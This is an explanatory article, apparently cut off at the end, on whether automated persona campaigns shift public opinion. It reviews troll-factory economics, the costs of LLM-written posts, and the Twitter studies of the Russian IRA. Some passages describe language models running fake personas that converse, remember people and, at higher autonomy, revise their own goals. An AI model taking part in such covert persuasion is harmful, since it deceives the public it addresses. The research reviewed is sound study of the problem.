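# How much can large numbers of automated personas shift public opinion?

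## What is an automated persona campaign, and how is a shift in opinion measured?

An automated persona campaign is an attempt to influence the public through many invented people whose words are written by software. Governments, parties and firms for hire have run fake social media accounts since at least the early 2010s, but for most of that time they needed staff to write the posts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a short post for a fraction of a cent, so one operator can keep thousands of fake accounts posting. Researchers disagree about how much this shifts public opinion. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it is because people measure different things and call them all influence.

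### Influence operations, personas, trolls and bots

An automated persona campaign is a type of influence operation, an organised, usually covert effort to affect what a public believes, discusses or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) includes true and false messages from any source, and efforts to distract people or rouse those who already agree as well as efforts to persuade. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright et al., 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as one state acting on the public of another. The wider definition fits the documented cases better, because many operators target their own citizens.

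A persona is an invented identity, with a name, a history and a manner, that an operator uses to post. A troll account is a fake account run by a person who is paid or directed to post. A bot is an account run by software, which may follow a simple rule, such as reposting everything with a certain hashtag, or use a language model to write its own messages. The distinction between troll and bot is not always clear in practice, because a person can have a model draft posts and then choose among them.

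Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, sort these mixtures into four levels:

1. Staff use a model to draft, translate or vary messages.
2. Many accounts keep up separate identities and push the same line, with people still directing them.
3. The programs adjust messages and targets to the response they get, with less supervision.
4. The system also revises its own intermediate goals and shares out the work.

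The term "automated persona campaign" covers the second level and all levels above it. As of October 2026, the same researchers saw no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous campaigns at scale. They expected campaigns run by teams of people and models to come first.

### From the troll factory to the language model

The best-known operation of the older kind belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes its routine, largely from press interviews with former employees. In 2015 it had about 400 staff, who worked 12-hour shifts. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments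 per shift. Each morning the writers received "technical tasks", each giving a news item and the conclusion commenters should reach, and they mixed the resulting posts with ordinary ones about cakes or music. The English-language section paid best, up to about $1,000 a month. According to the District of Columbia grand jury's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), more than 80 employees worked on the American project by July 2016. Day and night shifts posted to suit US time zones, and managers handed out lists of US holidays so that the fake Americans would mark the right ones. One account, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party, gathered 100,000 followers (Fortune, 2018).

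Wages were a large part of the cost of such an operation, and they are the first cost that language models change. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used Russian job advertisements and press reports of posting quotas to estimate that a short post by a human writer cost 44 cents on average, with a range of 6 cents to $1.91. At 2023 prices, a model could produce one for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

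That comparison flatters the machine, because most operators would want somebody to check the drafts. Musser therefore works out the cost of a post from a human-machine team as

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *α* how many times faster that person can check a draft than write one, *IC* the cost of running the model for one draft, and *p* the share of drafts good enough to use. Suppose that a writer's post costs 44 cents, checking is five times as fast as writing, a draft costs 1 cent and half the drafts are usable. A finished post then costs (8.8 + 1) / 0.5, or about 20 cents. This is less than half the old price, but nothing like the forty-fold saving that the raw figures suggest. Musser put the largest likely saving at about 70 per cent, for a highly reliable model. An operator who does not care about the odd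 blunder can skip the checking and save far more.

The cost gap is wider for longer texts. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, estimated that ten news articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial Chinese writing service and 30 cents from one of Google's models. Neither estimate includes the accounts or getting anyone to look at them, and Musser notes that for some operations these cost more than the writing.

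A language model can also word every message differently, whereas older bot networks were easy to find because they repeated the same sentences. The model's messages pass fairly well as human writing. Williams and colleagues showed 2,340 people in Britain a mixture of human-written and machine-written election disinformation. They tested thirteen models, all now at least two years old, and for nine of them, participants thought that a person had written more than half of the model's items.

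Models also write in dozens of languages at little extra cost, as Quelle and colleagues point out, but the quality is uneven. Schroeder and colleagues report large gaps between English and many African languages. They add that even a grammatical sentence may fail to engage readers whose politics and history the model has learned poorly.

The most novel change is that an automated persona can now hold a conversation. Simple bots could only broadcast, but a program built on a language model can answer a stranger's objection, store the exchange, and return a month later with the same biography and grievances. IRA staff could do this too, but their working hours limited how many people they could engage. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, treat lasting identity and memory as defining features of the coordinated campaigns they fear, in which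 many personas together might pass for a majority.

### Seven outcomes that people confuse

Reports on influence operations tend to give one impressive number. It may refer to any of the following.

| Outcome | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Posts made | Messages the operator published | Whether anyone saw them |
| Potential exposure | People who follow an account in whose timeline a post appeared | Whether they read it |
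| Engagement | Likes, shares, comments and clicks | Whether those people already agreed, or were jeering |
| Change of attitude | Movement in survey answers about an issue or candidate | Whether it lasts or affects behaviour |
| Change of vote | People who switch candidate, turn out or stay at home | Which of many influences caused it |
| Change in what people discuss | The share of news or conversation that a topic takes up | Whether anyone's view of the topic moved |
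| Change in what people think others believe | Estimates of how common an opinion is | Whether they adopt that opinion themselves |

The IRA's record on Twitter shows that the first row is a poor guide to the fourth. Its staff produced 10.4 million tweets, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Most of these could not have swayed an American voter, since only 2.9 million of the tweets that Twitter released as the IRA's in October 2018 were in English, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022). Americans sent roughly one billion tweets and retweets about the election between August 2015 and election day. Even if every English-language IRA tweet had concerned the election and fallen within those months, which is far from true, they would have come to about 0.3 per cent of that traffic. A small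 group of users received most of them. Some of that group scrolled past, and some of those who stopped to read already held the view expressed. The number of people whom the tweets had any chance of persuading therefore can't be calculated from the 10.4 million total.

The same mistake is easy to make with potential exposure, where the numbers are larger. Facebook told Congress that the IRA's free posts had reached as many as 126 million users. The Day's *13 Russian suspects indicted for interference in 2016 US election* reports that figure alongside two smaller ones: 11.4 million users reached by paid advertisements, and nearly 340,000 who took notice of events that the IRA had organised through its pages. The largest figure is several hundred times the smallest, although all three describe the same operation, and none of them measures how many people changed their minds.

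Engagement requires a person to do something, but Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate stand-ins for social influence. A single enthusiast can supply hundreds of engagements, although the totals can be large. One IRA page, "Blacktivist", collected 11.2 million on Facebook. The IRA tracked comments and responses to judge its pages, so its managers may have known little more than outsiders about the pages' effect on opinion. As for votes, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* states that the indictment contains no allegation that the conduct altered the outcome of the election.

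### Scale points and votes

Most studies of persuasion measure the fourth outcome, change of attitude. Researchers typically ask people to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. The two ends might be complete disagreement and complete agreement with a policy, or certain support for one candidate and certain support for the other. Each step is called a scale point. Headlines often wrongly report scale points as percentages of the vote.

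Suppose 1,000 voters are placed on a scale from 0 (candidate A) to 100 (candidate B), and everyone above 50 votes for B. A campaign then moves every voter 3 points towards B. This changes the votes only of people who stood between 47 and 50, and a divided electorate has few of them. If 450 voters start below 20, 450 start above 80, and the other 100 are spread evenly in between, 5 people switch to B, and B's share of the vote rises by half a percentage point.

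How many votes a 3-point average shift changes depends on where people start. If all 1,000 were spaced evenly along the whole scale, the same band would hold 30 people, and a 3-point shift would change 3 per cent of the votes. The number also depends on who moves. If 30 voters swing from 0 to 100 while the other 970 stay put, the average still shifts by 3 points, and those 30 change their votes. Because a slight shift in everybody and a large shift in a few can produce the same average, careful researchers also report how many people crossed the midpoint, or ask people directly how they intend to vote.

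### Standard deviations

Studies use different scales to measure opinion. Some use a scale from 0 to 100, some offer seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and others add up the answers to several questions. To compare results across scales, researchers express a shift in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread.

Suppose five people answer 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Their average is 50, and their distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points. The squares of these distances are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 400, which average 200. The group's standard deviation (SD) is the square root of 200, or about 14. A second group answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives the same average but an SD of about 28. If everyone moves by 3 points, the shift is 0.21 SD in the first group and 0.11 SD in the second. On a question that splits a country into camps, answers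 are widely spread, so a shift of a given number of points looks small when expressed in SD.

A standard deviation (SD), like a scale point, is not a percentage. For example, Almond and colleagues counted troll tweets, not opinions, and found that the IRA's English-language output fell by 0.34 SD on Russian public holidays, which was a drop of 41 per cent from the daily average.

### Panel studies and randomized experiments

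Measuring a change in opinion does not show what caused it. Researchers can look for the cause with a panel study, in which they question the same people at least twice and compare those who came across the campaign with those who did not. This lets them observe real accounts in real feeds during an election. But people choose whom to follow. A voter who drifts to the right over a summer may start following a fake Republican account because of that drift, and in the data it will look as though the account had moved the voter. A panel study can also understate what a campaign could do. If the campaign mostly reaches people who are already at 95 on the scale, they have hardly any room to move, and the study will find almost no effect even if the same posts would have worked on somebody at 50. Researchers adjust for age, party and earlier opinions, but they can only adjust for what they have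 measured. The result is a correlation, and how closely it reflects the campaign's actual effect depends on how good the adjustment is.

In a randomized experiment, chance alone decides who sees the message. The researcher shows it to one group and something unrelated (or nothing) to the other, then compares their answers. A difference too large for chance to explain must come from the message. A natural experiment falls between the two methods, because an outside event determines exposure to the message. Almond and colleagues used Russian holidays in this way, reasoning that the holiday calendar in St Petersburg is unrelated to the day's news in America.

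Experiments give clear evidence about causes, but their setting is artificial. Participants have agreed to take part, usually read the message to the end, and often answer the questions minutes later. An experiment therefore estimates a message's effect on people who read it, while a campaign on a social network must first get people to read its messages. If a message moves its readers' opinions by an average of 3 points and one person in a hundred reads it, the average opinion of the population moves by 0.03 points.

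## Did the Russian troll accounts of 2016 and 2017 change the views of people who saw them?

Two groups of researchers have looked for a change in the views of American Twitter users who saw the trolls, and neither found one. Each group happened to have surveyed the same people more than once for another purpose, and had their Twitter names, before Twitter gave researchers its list of Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts. They could then use the list to identify which respondents had come across the trolls and check whether those people's answers had changed more than everyone else's.

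Only one of the two studies covers the election itself. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used a panel of 1,496 Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and the end of October 2016, and asked them after the election whether they had voted and for whom. The researchers retrieved everything that the accounts each respondent followed had posted or reposted in the eight months before election day, about 1.2 billion tweets. They searched these for tweets by the IRA and by smaller Chinese, Iranian and Venezuelan operations.

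Each match counts as a potential exposure. Twitter did not give researchers records of who viewed what, so nobody knows which of these tweets the respondents read.

### Who received the posts

By this measure, 63 per cent of respondents had at least one IRA post in their timelines. If the same was true of all of the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter, the IRA potentially reached about 32 million of them. Twitter's own figures had not shown how many people saw the posts. The company counted 288 million views of IRA tweets in the two and a half months around the election, which includes many people more than once, and 1.4 million interactions, which excludes people who saw the tweets but didn't interact with them.

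Most of the 32 million people had almost no IRA posts to see. Eady and colleagues found that 1 per cent of respondents had 70 per cent of the exposures to these posts, and 10 per cent had 98 per cent. Their data contain roughly 680,000 exposures, from which we can work out what a typical person in each group received.

| Respondents, ranked by exposure | Number of people | Share of exposures | IRA posts per person in eight months |
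|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 15 | 70% | about 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | about 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 1,346 | 2% | about 10 |

Ten posts in eight months is very little. Across the whole sample, IRA material made up about one tweet in 1,800. Some unevenness in exposure is normal on social media, but exposure to ordinary political content was spread much more evenly. The top 1 per cent had 24 per cent of exposures to news organisations' posts and 37 per cent of exposures to politicians' posts.

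The supply was just as concentrated, with one per cent of the IRA's accounts producing 89 per cent of the IRA content in people's timelines. Most of the personas had almost no audience, so an operator who adds more like these should not expect readership to grow in proportion. The successful ones depended on real people to share their posts. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that the respondent followed.

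In the last month of the campaign, when the IRA was busiest, the average respondent had about 4 IRA posts a day in their timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A few heavily exposed respondents had nearly all of the IRA posts, and the median respondent had none.

The posts also went largely to people who already agreed with them. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their timelines as Democrats or Independents did, and exposure rose steadily with attachment to the Republican Party. The researchers checked for a second peak among strong Democrats, whom the trolls might have tried to turn against Hillary Clinton, and found none. In *Talking to Trolls*, Linvill, Warren and Moore also found that users who mentioned IRA accounts in the month before the election were overwhelmingly supportive of them.

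*Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* describes IRA trolls who played on racial and political identities to get into separate groups of real users, on the left as well as the right. Some of that work aimed to discourage Black people from voting. A national sample of 1,496 people contains few members of any one such group, so an effect limited to Black Twitter users could easily be too diluted to show up in the average.

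### Opinions and votes in 2016

Eady and colleagues tested whether each respondent's attitudes changed between April and October. In both months, respondents placed themselves on 0 to 100 scales for eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, tariffs on China and a ban on Muslim travellers. They also rated their own ideology. The researchers aligned all the scales so that a higher number meant closer agreement with Donald Trump, then subtracted the April answer from the October one.

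This subtraction removes whatever stays fixed about a person. Suppose that one respondent supports the wall at 60 in April and 66 in October, and another goes from 20 to 25. The first is much more favourable to the wall in both months, perhaps because of upbringing or party, but the comparison uses only the changes of 6 and 5. A regression then asks whether the people with more IRA posts in their timelines changed more. In its simplest form it is

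*change* = *a* + *b* × log(1 + *x*) + *e*

where *x* is the number of IRA posts in a person's timeline, *a* the average drift of people who had none, and *e* everything else that moved that person. The slope *b* is the quantity of interest. If the posts pulled people towards Trump, it should be positive. The logarithm makes each tenfold increase count equally, so that going from 9 posts to 99 adds as much as going from 99 to 999. Without it, the 15 people with tens of thousands of posts would decide the result almost alone. The researchers also ran a cruder version, which only asked whether a person had any IRA posts or none.

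Neither version showed a shift towards Trump on the issues or on ideology. To measure polarization, the researchers used respondents' placements of the two candidates on the same nine scales. The distance between the placements shows how far apart a person believes the candidates to be. That distance did not grow more among exposed respondents, as it should have if the trolls were driving Americans apart. Of all the estimates for issues and polarization, two passed the usual test of statistical significance, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated greater polarization. None was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

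To measure changes in vote choice, the researchers compared the candidate each person preferred in April with the one they chose in November. A move from Clinton to Trump scored +1, a move from Trump to Clinton −1, and no change 0. A broader measure also counted people who left their April candidate for a third party or stayed at home, because the IRA may have been content for Clinton to lose votes even if Trump didn't gain them. A third measure compared survey rankings in April and October.

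The researchers used the fitted model to predict everyone's score twice, first with the IRA posts each person actually had and then with none. The average difference was −0.18 percentage points, so the campaign was associated with a very slightly lower vote for Trump, but zero is well within the 90 per cent interval of −1.15 to +0.78. The other two measures gave −0.4. These differences are small and opposite to the campaign's aim, and they are best read as no evidence of an effect rather than as a sign that the trolls helped Clinton.

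### The accounts still running in late 2017

In the earlier of the two studies, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) analyzed two surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, carried out in October and November 2017, a year after the election. The surveys were part of an experiment that paid some respondents to follow a bot posting messages from the other party's opinion leaders, and the researchers adjusted for this.

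Bail and colleagues measured interaction with the trolls, whereas Eady and colleagues counted what could have appeared in a timeline. Interaction meant liking or retweeting a troll's tweet, liking a tweet that mentioned a troll, following a troll, or following somebody who mentioned one. Of the respondents, 19 per cent had interacted with an IRA account in at least one of these ways. Twitter's figure for its users was about 2 per cent, so this was an unusually political group. Even among those who did interact, the trolls accounted for an average of 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

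The main analysis compares 44 people who first interacted with a troll between the two surveys with 1,106 who had not interacted with one. It uses six outcomes:

- how warmly respondents felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100
- how unhappy they would be to have one of its members as a relative, friend or colleague
- where they placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative
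- their answers to ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

The statistical method, a Bayesian causal forest, combines many small decision trees. Some trees predict how much a person would have changed without contact with a troll, based on their party, age, income, interest in news and other traits. Others estimate how much that contact added, which can differ between kinds of people. The model also accounts for how likely each person was to encounter a troll, which helps avoid attributing to the trolls changes that were typical of the people they attracted.

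The model showed no significant effect on any of the six outcomes. It also showed no substantial differences between frequent and occasional Twitter users, or between people with high and low interest in the news. There was only weak evidence that Republicans and Democrats differed in how many political accounts they followed afterwards.

As in 2016, the people in contact with the trolls were poor targets. The best predictor of interaction was how heavily the political accounts a person followed leaned toward their own party, then interest in politics and time spent on Twitter. Unlike in the election-year study, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was too small to be significant. The two studies used different samples and measures of contact, so this may not reflect a real change in whom the trolls reached.

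The 2017 study can be criticized for starting late, because Twitter had suspended many IRA accounts early that year and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to about 100. Bail and colleagues reply that three-quarters of the accounts their respondents encountered dated from before the suspensions and had large followings, so the surviving accounts were probably among the more effective ones. They also used older answers from YouGov's files to test for change between February 2016 and April 2018. This gave them 213 people who had interacted with a troll at least once, including 110 who had interacted at least twice and 67 at least three times. More interaction did not bring a significant change.

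The second test covers a longer period, but it could miss changes in opinion because the only question YouGov had asked consistently over those years was a five-point ideology scale. A conservative who became angrier about immigration would give the same answer as before, and the researchers concede that people may not easily change how they label themselves.

### What a null result can rule out

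A study that finds no significant effect may have shown that any effect is tiny, or may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, complains that psychologists routinely confuse the two. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a single journal, almost always based on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test is a way to tell the difference. No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a researcher can choose the smallest effect worth caring about and check whether the data rule out effects that large. With a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations (SD), the researcher tests whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were +0.2 SD or more, and then whether they would be surprising if it were −0.2 SD or less. If both are true, the effect very probably lies between the two. The researcher can get the same result by checking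 whether a 90 per cent confidence interval fits entirely between the thresholds.

Eady and colleagues ran this test on their 18 outcomes for issues and polarization. For 17 of them, the test ruled out any relationship larger than 0.2 SD. The estimates were about 0.05 SD for issues and 0.06 SD for polarization.

That threshold is conventional but not especially strict. If the changes in people's answers on an issue between April and October had an SD of 25 scale points (an illustrative guess), 0.2 SD would be 5 points. A campaign that moved its audience by 2 or 3 points on the border wall would have fallen below the threshold. For comparison, the same paper cites a field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 SD. An IRA effect ten times that size would still have been below the threshold.

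The 2017 study had even less power. The typical chance error in a comparison between 44 people and 1,106 people is √(1/44 + 1/1,106), or about 0.15 SD. A 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 times that distance on either side, so even if the two groups had changed by the same amount, a simple comparison could not have excluded an effect of 0.25 SD. The causal forest may do somewhat better, and the longer test with 213 people would lower that limit to about 0.12 SD, though only for the five-point scale. Lakens calculates that a study needs 429 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of excluding effects of 0.2 SD. For 0.1 SD it needs 1,713 in each, and few researchers will find that many survey respondents who encountered a Russian troll.

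Both studies are therefore strong evidence against the grand claims made at the time, such as the New York Times's description of the campaign as "the Pearl Harbor of the social media age" (quoted by Bail and colleagues). They provide much less evidence about whether the trolls had a small effect.

### Exposure that nobody saw

The use of potential exposure adds to the uncertainty. Responding to objections in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023), Joshua Tucker, a co-author of the election study, described the exposure counts as an upper limit. Someone who follows 10 accounts and looks at Twitter every day will see everything those accounts post, while someone who follows 10,000 and looks once a month will see a tiny fraction.

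The top 15 respondents probably resembled the second person more than the first. They had around 140 IRA posts a day in their timelines, on top of everything else, and probably didn't read them all. If many people who count as heavily exposed saw very little, the estimated slope will be too close to zero. Because of this error, we can learn little from the estimate about how persuasive an IRA tweet was to somebody who read it, but rather more about what the campaign achieved among Twitter users in general, most of whom scrolled past.

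Tucker replies that exposure was so uneven that the measure still separates people who saw many IRA posts from people who saw almost none. That seems right for the extremes, but it helps less when comparing people who had any exposure with people who had none. Exposed people outside the top tenth averaged fewer than twenty posts each over eight months. A survey is unlikely to detect the effect of so few posts, even if they were persuasive.

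In the 2017 study, Bail and colleagues could not count people who saw a troll's post through a friend's retweet, because Twitter had deleted the retweets of IRA messages along with the originals. They judged that this was unlikely to change their findings, partly because their respondents' contact with trolls came far more often through mentions. But in 2016, people saw IRA posts mainly through retweets. If that was also true in 2017, some of the 1,106 people in the comparison group had also seen IRA posts, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

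### Did the exposed people differ to begin with?

Neither study assigned people to see the troll accounts. Bail and colleagues call such an experiment highly unethical, and Tucker adds that it is too late to run one for 2016. Some other difference between people who saw the trolls and people who didn't could therefore be hiding an effect.

The most familiar kind of bias would have created a false link between the trolls and support for Trump, because voters who were already warming to him would have followed more pro-Trump accounts. The researchers found no link. They also point out that most exposure was incidental, through other people's retweets, and that results were much the same when they looked only at whether a respondent followed an IRA account directly. The researchers do not claim that exposure was random, since people choose whom to follow, and they do not call their estimates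 causal.

The heavily exposed users were mostly strong Republicans who had little room to move, and this problem is harder to dismiss. The vote scoring has the same problem, because a person who preferred Trump in April can score only 0 or −1, and a person who preferred Clinton only 0 or +1. Since the IRA's posts went mainly to Republicans, this alone would tend to make the estimate negative, and all the vote estimates are negative. Eady and colleagues also ran a model that accounts for April preferences and got substantially the same result, so the scoring probably does not explain the null result. But no model can show how undecided voters would have responded to thousands of posts they never received. The researchers accept this, and write that a different audience could well have produced a different relationship.

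The first survey took place in April 2016, but the IRA's American work began around 2014, according to the indictment that Almond and colleagues cite. If a troll had changed somebody's mind in 2015, that change would already be part of the baseline. Almond and colleagues' own study, of Russian holidays and election odds, does not use surveys.

### Facebook and Instagram

Critics of the election study have mostly complained that it looked at Twitter. The writer Jack Holmes, quoted in the American journalism magazine CJR, asked why anyone would study Twitter when the Russian effort had focused on Facebook, and compared this to "studying a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River".

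Whether Twitter was a minor part of the IRA's campaign depends on the measure. The IRA posted far more often there, with over 57,000 posts in 2016 compared with 2,400 on Facebook and 2,600 on Instagram, according to figures that Bail and colleagues cite. But post counts don't measure audience size, and some of the IRA's Facebook pages drew millions of reactions. Eady and colleagues argue that the IRA's reach on Facebook and Twitter was similar relative to each platform's size. Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter, and its estimate of 126 million people reached is about four times their figure of 32 million for Twitter. However, Facebook's estimate covers two years and theirs covers eight months.

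Similar reach would not guarantee a similar effect. Facebook carried the IRA's advertisements and its invitations to rallies, and the election study left out images and videos even on Twitter. Tucker responded to the criticism by saying that his group had no comparable data from Facebook and that its findings apply only to Twitter. The findings do not cover the rest of the Russian effort, which included the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. They also do not cover news stories that quoted IRA tweets, or the effects of Americans' later belief that the interference had worked.

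Some readers made that mistake. CJR reports that the commentator Glenn Greenwald took the study as proof that the whole concern about Russia was a deranged conspiracy theory. But the study starts from the premise that Russia tried to interfere, and Tucker considers the attempt a national security threat whether or not it changed any votes.

### From Twitter users to the Wisconsin result

Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states that decided the election, by 0.77 percentage points. Eady and colleagues compare this margin with their simulations, in which the predicted gain for Trump was below 0.7 points 95 per cent of the time. (The interval they give elsewhere implies a slightly different limit, 0.78 points.) On its face, the trolls' largest plausible effect was almost as big as the margin.

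The two numbers measure different things and need two adjustments before they can be compared. The first shrinks the 0.7 points, which applies only to Twitter users, who made up 21 per cent of American adults. The second enlarges it, because the study counts each person who moves from Clinton to Trump once, but each such switch changes the margin between the candidates by two votes.

If Twitter users turn out at the same rate as everyone else, they make up 21,000 of every 100,000 voters. If 0.7 per cent of them, the upper limit, switched from Clinton to Trump, that would be 147 people, and the margin would move by 294 votes. Trump won Wisconsin by 770 votes per 100,000, so even at the upper limit the trolls would account for less than two-fifths of his lead. To produce the whole lead, they would have had to switch about 1.8 per cent of all Twitter users. At 0.7 per cent, Twitter users would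 have had to make up 55 per cent of Wisconsin's voters.

This makes it unlikely that people who read IRA tweets on Twitter decided the result in Wisconsin. A shift at the upper limit could have overturned Trump's lead of about 0.2 points in Michigan, but Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president. However, the limit allows only for chance error in the survey, so it would be too low if the exposure measure or the choice of whom to follow had hidden a real effect. It also comes from a national sample, so the effect could have been stronger in one state. Tucker is also cautious because the election was so close that a tiny fraction of voters could have changed the outcome, and almost anything, including the weather, might have moved that many.

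The 0.7-point limit rules out a decisive effect for Twitter but not for Facebook, which had 3.5 times as many users, or roughly 73 per cent of American adults. If those users had moved by the full 0.7 points, the margin would have shifted by about 1 point, which is more than Trump's lead. There is no evidence that they moved that much, and the best estimate for Twitter is close to zero.

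## Is there evidence that any earlier campaign did move opinion?

There is evidence that earlier campaigns moved opinion, but most of it concerns television and state news outlets, and little concerns fake people. The evidence that the IRA had an effect comes mainly from two statistical studies of 2016, one of betting odds and one of polls, and neither is strong enough to overturn the survey results. Experiments and studies of broadcasting show more convincingly that propaganda can change minds, though under conditions that the trolls on Twitter seldom had.

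### Russian holidays and American betting odds

Almond and colleagues used Russian holidays as a natural experiment. They compared days instead of people, so their results did not depend on who had chosen to follow the trolls. If something about the US election changes on Victory Day (9 May) or Russia Day (12 June) and then changes back, the drop in troll posts on the holiday is a plausible cause.

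The trolls' English-language output fell by more than a third on Russian holidays, with no decline in the days before. The researchers then needed an American outcome measured daily, so they used PredictIt, a website where Americans trade contracts that pay a dollar if a given candidate wins. A price of 52 cents implies a 52 per cent chance of winning. They compared the odds on each Russian holiday between November 2014 and November 2016 with the odds over the surrounding three weeks, adjusting for the day of the week, the time of year and American holidays.

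On Russian holidays, the Democrats' chance of winning was about 1 percentage point higher than on neighbouring days, and the Republicans' about 1 point lower. The standard error was 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the result is statistically significant. An older betting market in Iowa showed a similar pattern. American holidays made no difference.

If the Republicans lose 1 point when a third of the posts disappear, then by simple proportion they would lose 3 points if all of them did. The researchers mention this figure but do not rely on it. Staff who were at home were also not posting on Facebook, on Instagram, or from Twitter accounts that the company never caught. The calculation would attribute any effect of those other accounts to the known Twitter accounts.

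This is the nearest thing to a randomized experiment on the IRA's campaign, but it covers only 15 holidays. If the odds happened to jump 5 points towards the Democrats on three of them, that would produce the whole average. The study's 315 daily observations protect against such chance jumps less than their number suggests, because they come from 15 windows of 21 days, some of which overlap. For example, 1 May and 9 May fall within each other's windows. The count of 15 also seems to include New Year's Day, although the researchers write that they left it out because Americans celebrate it too.

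Almond and colleagues found that holidays had no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, but their data covered only eight holidays, all very early in that campaign. They also found no effect on stock prices or on an index of how happy the words in English-language tweets are. They suggest that the trolling had a narrow political effect, but the same pattern would appear if the 2016 result were due to chance.

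Betting prices are also a poor measure of public opinion, because they reflect what a small group of traders expects. In a market with little trading, a few people can move the price. The Iowa market had about a hundredth of PredictIt's volume, and its traders were following the same news, so its agreement with PredictIt adds little evidence.

Even if the trolls had been winning voters for Trump, one quiet day would not undo months of persuasion, so it should also not lead a sensible trader to revise the chances in an election a year away. A brief dip makes more sense if the posts affected the traders themselves, perhaps by making Trump look popular that day. But the IRA's English-language output fell by only about 200 tweets on an average holiday between 2012 and 2017. The drop was probably larger during the campaign, when Americans were sending about 2 million election tweets a day. Even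 a drop of 1,000 would have removed one tweet in 2,000, which no trader would notice. Unless the IRA's absence from other platforms mattered far more, chance is the most likely explanation.

### Retweets and the polls

Ruck (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, looked for a link over weeks rather than days. The method, vector autoregression, tests whether the past of one series helps to predict another. In its simplest form, the equation for the polls is

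*poll this week* = *a* + *b* × *poll last week* + *c* × *retweets last week* + *e*

where *retweets* counts how often people shared IRA tweets and *e* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If *c* is above zero, last week's retweets contain information about this week's poll that last week's poll did not. For Trump they did, at a lag of about one week, and the polls did not in turn predict later retweets. The Washington Post quotes the central estimate: 25,000 extra retweets a week predicted a rise of about one per cent in Trump's poll numbers.

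This kind of prediction does not show that the retweets moved the polls. As Reason (2019) objected, Trump was winning over Republicans as the election approached, and pro-Trump posts from any source would have found a growing audience. The retweets could also have risen before the polls without affecting them, because activity on Twitter changes faster than published polls. After a good day for Trump, his supporters share more posts within hours, including some by trolls, while a poll reflecting that day may come out a week later.

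The size of the estimate also suggests that the retweets and Trump's support had a common cause. One per cent of roughly 130 million voters is 1.3 million people, so each additional retweet would have had to gain him about 52 supporters.

An early version of another study of 2016 contained an even larger estimate, that bots had added 3.23 percentage points to one candidate's vote. According to Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018), this figure came only from Twitter traffic on the day before the election, when the bots had helped Clinton. The published version, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2021), covered the relationship between tweets and votes only in an appendix. The researchers wrote that they could not establish causal effects, and concluded instead that bots might increase polarization.

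Their main evidence is about how much people post. During the Brexit campaign, human Leave supporters made about two extra posts after a message from a bot that supported leaving the European Union. Remain supporters made about 0.7 extra posts after a message from a Remain bot. People on the opposite side hardly responded, and the extra activity faded within two to four hours. Some of the accounts counted as bots may have been human enthusiasts, because the researchers flagged any account that tweeted unusually often in a day or at least five times between midnight and 6 a.m.

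Gorodnichenko and colleagues also looked for people who changed sides, counting anyone who posted in favour of one side, retweeted a bot from the other, and then posted in favour of the bot's side. About 6 per cent of active users in the American sample did this at least once, and about 10 per cent in the British sample. But people who retweet a message for the other side may have changed their minds already, and the count does not show how many switched without retweeting a bot. Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020) faced the same difficulty in *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact by Russia's Internet Research Agency*. They found changes in how often people tweeted, and in what tone, during the year after an IRA account first contacted them, but did not attribute these to the contact.

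### Experiments with real propaganda

An experiment can rule out common causes, but few researchers have run one with material from a real operation. The literature review in *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* (Arcos, Gertrudix and colleagues, 2022) found 21 studies of whether fact-checking or debunking works and only a handful on how disinformation affects people.

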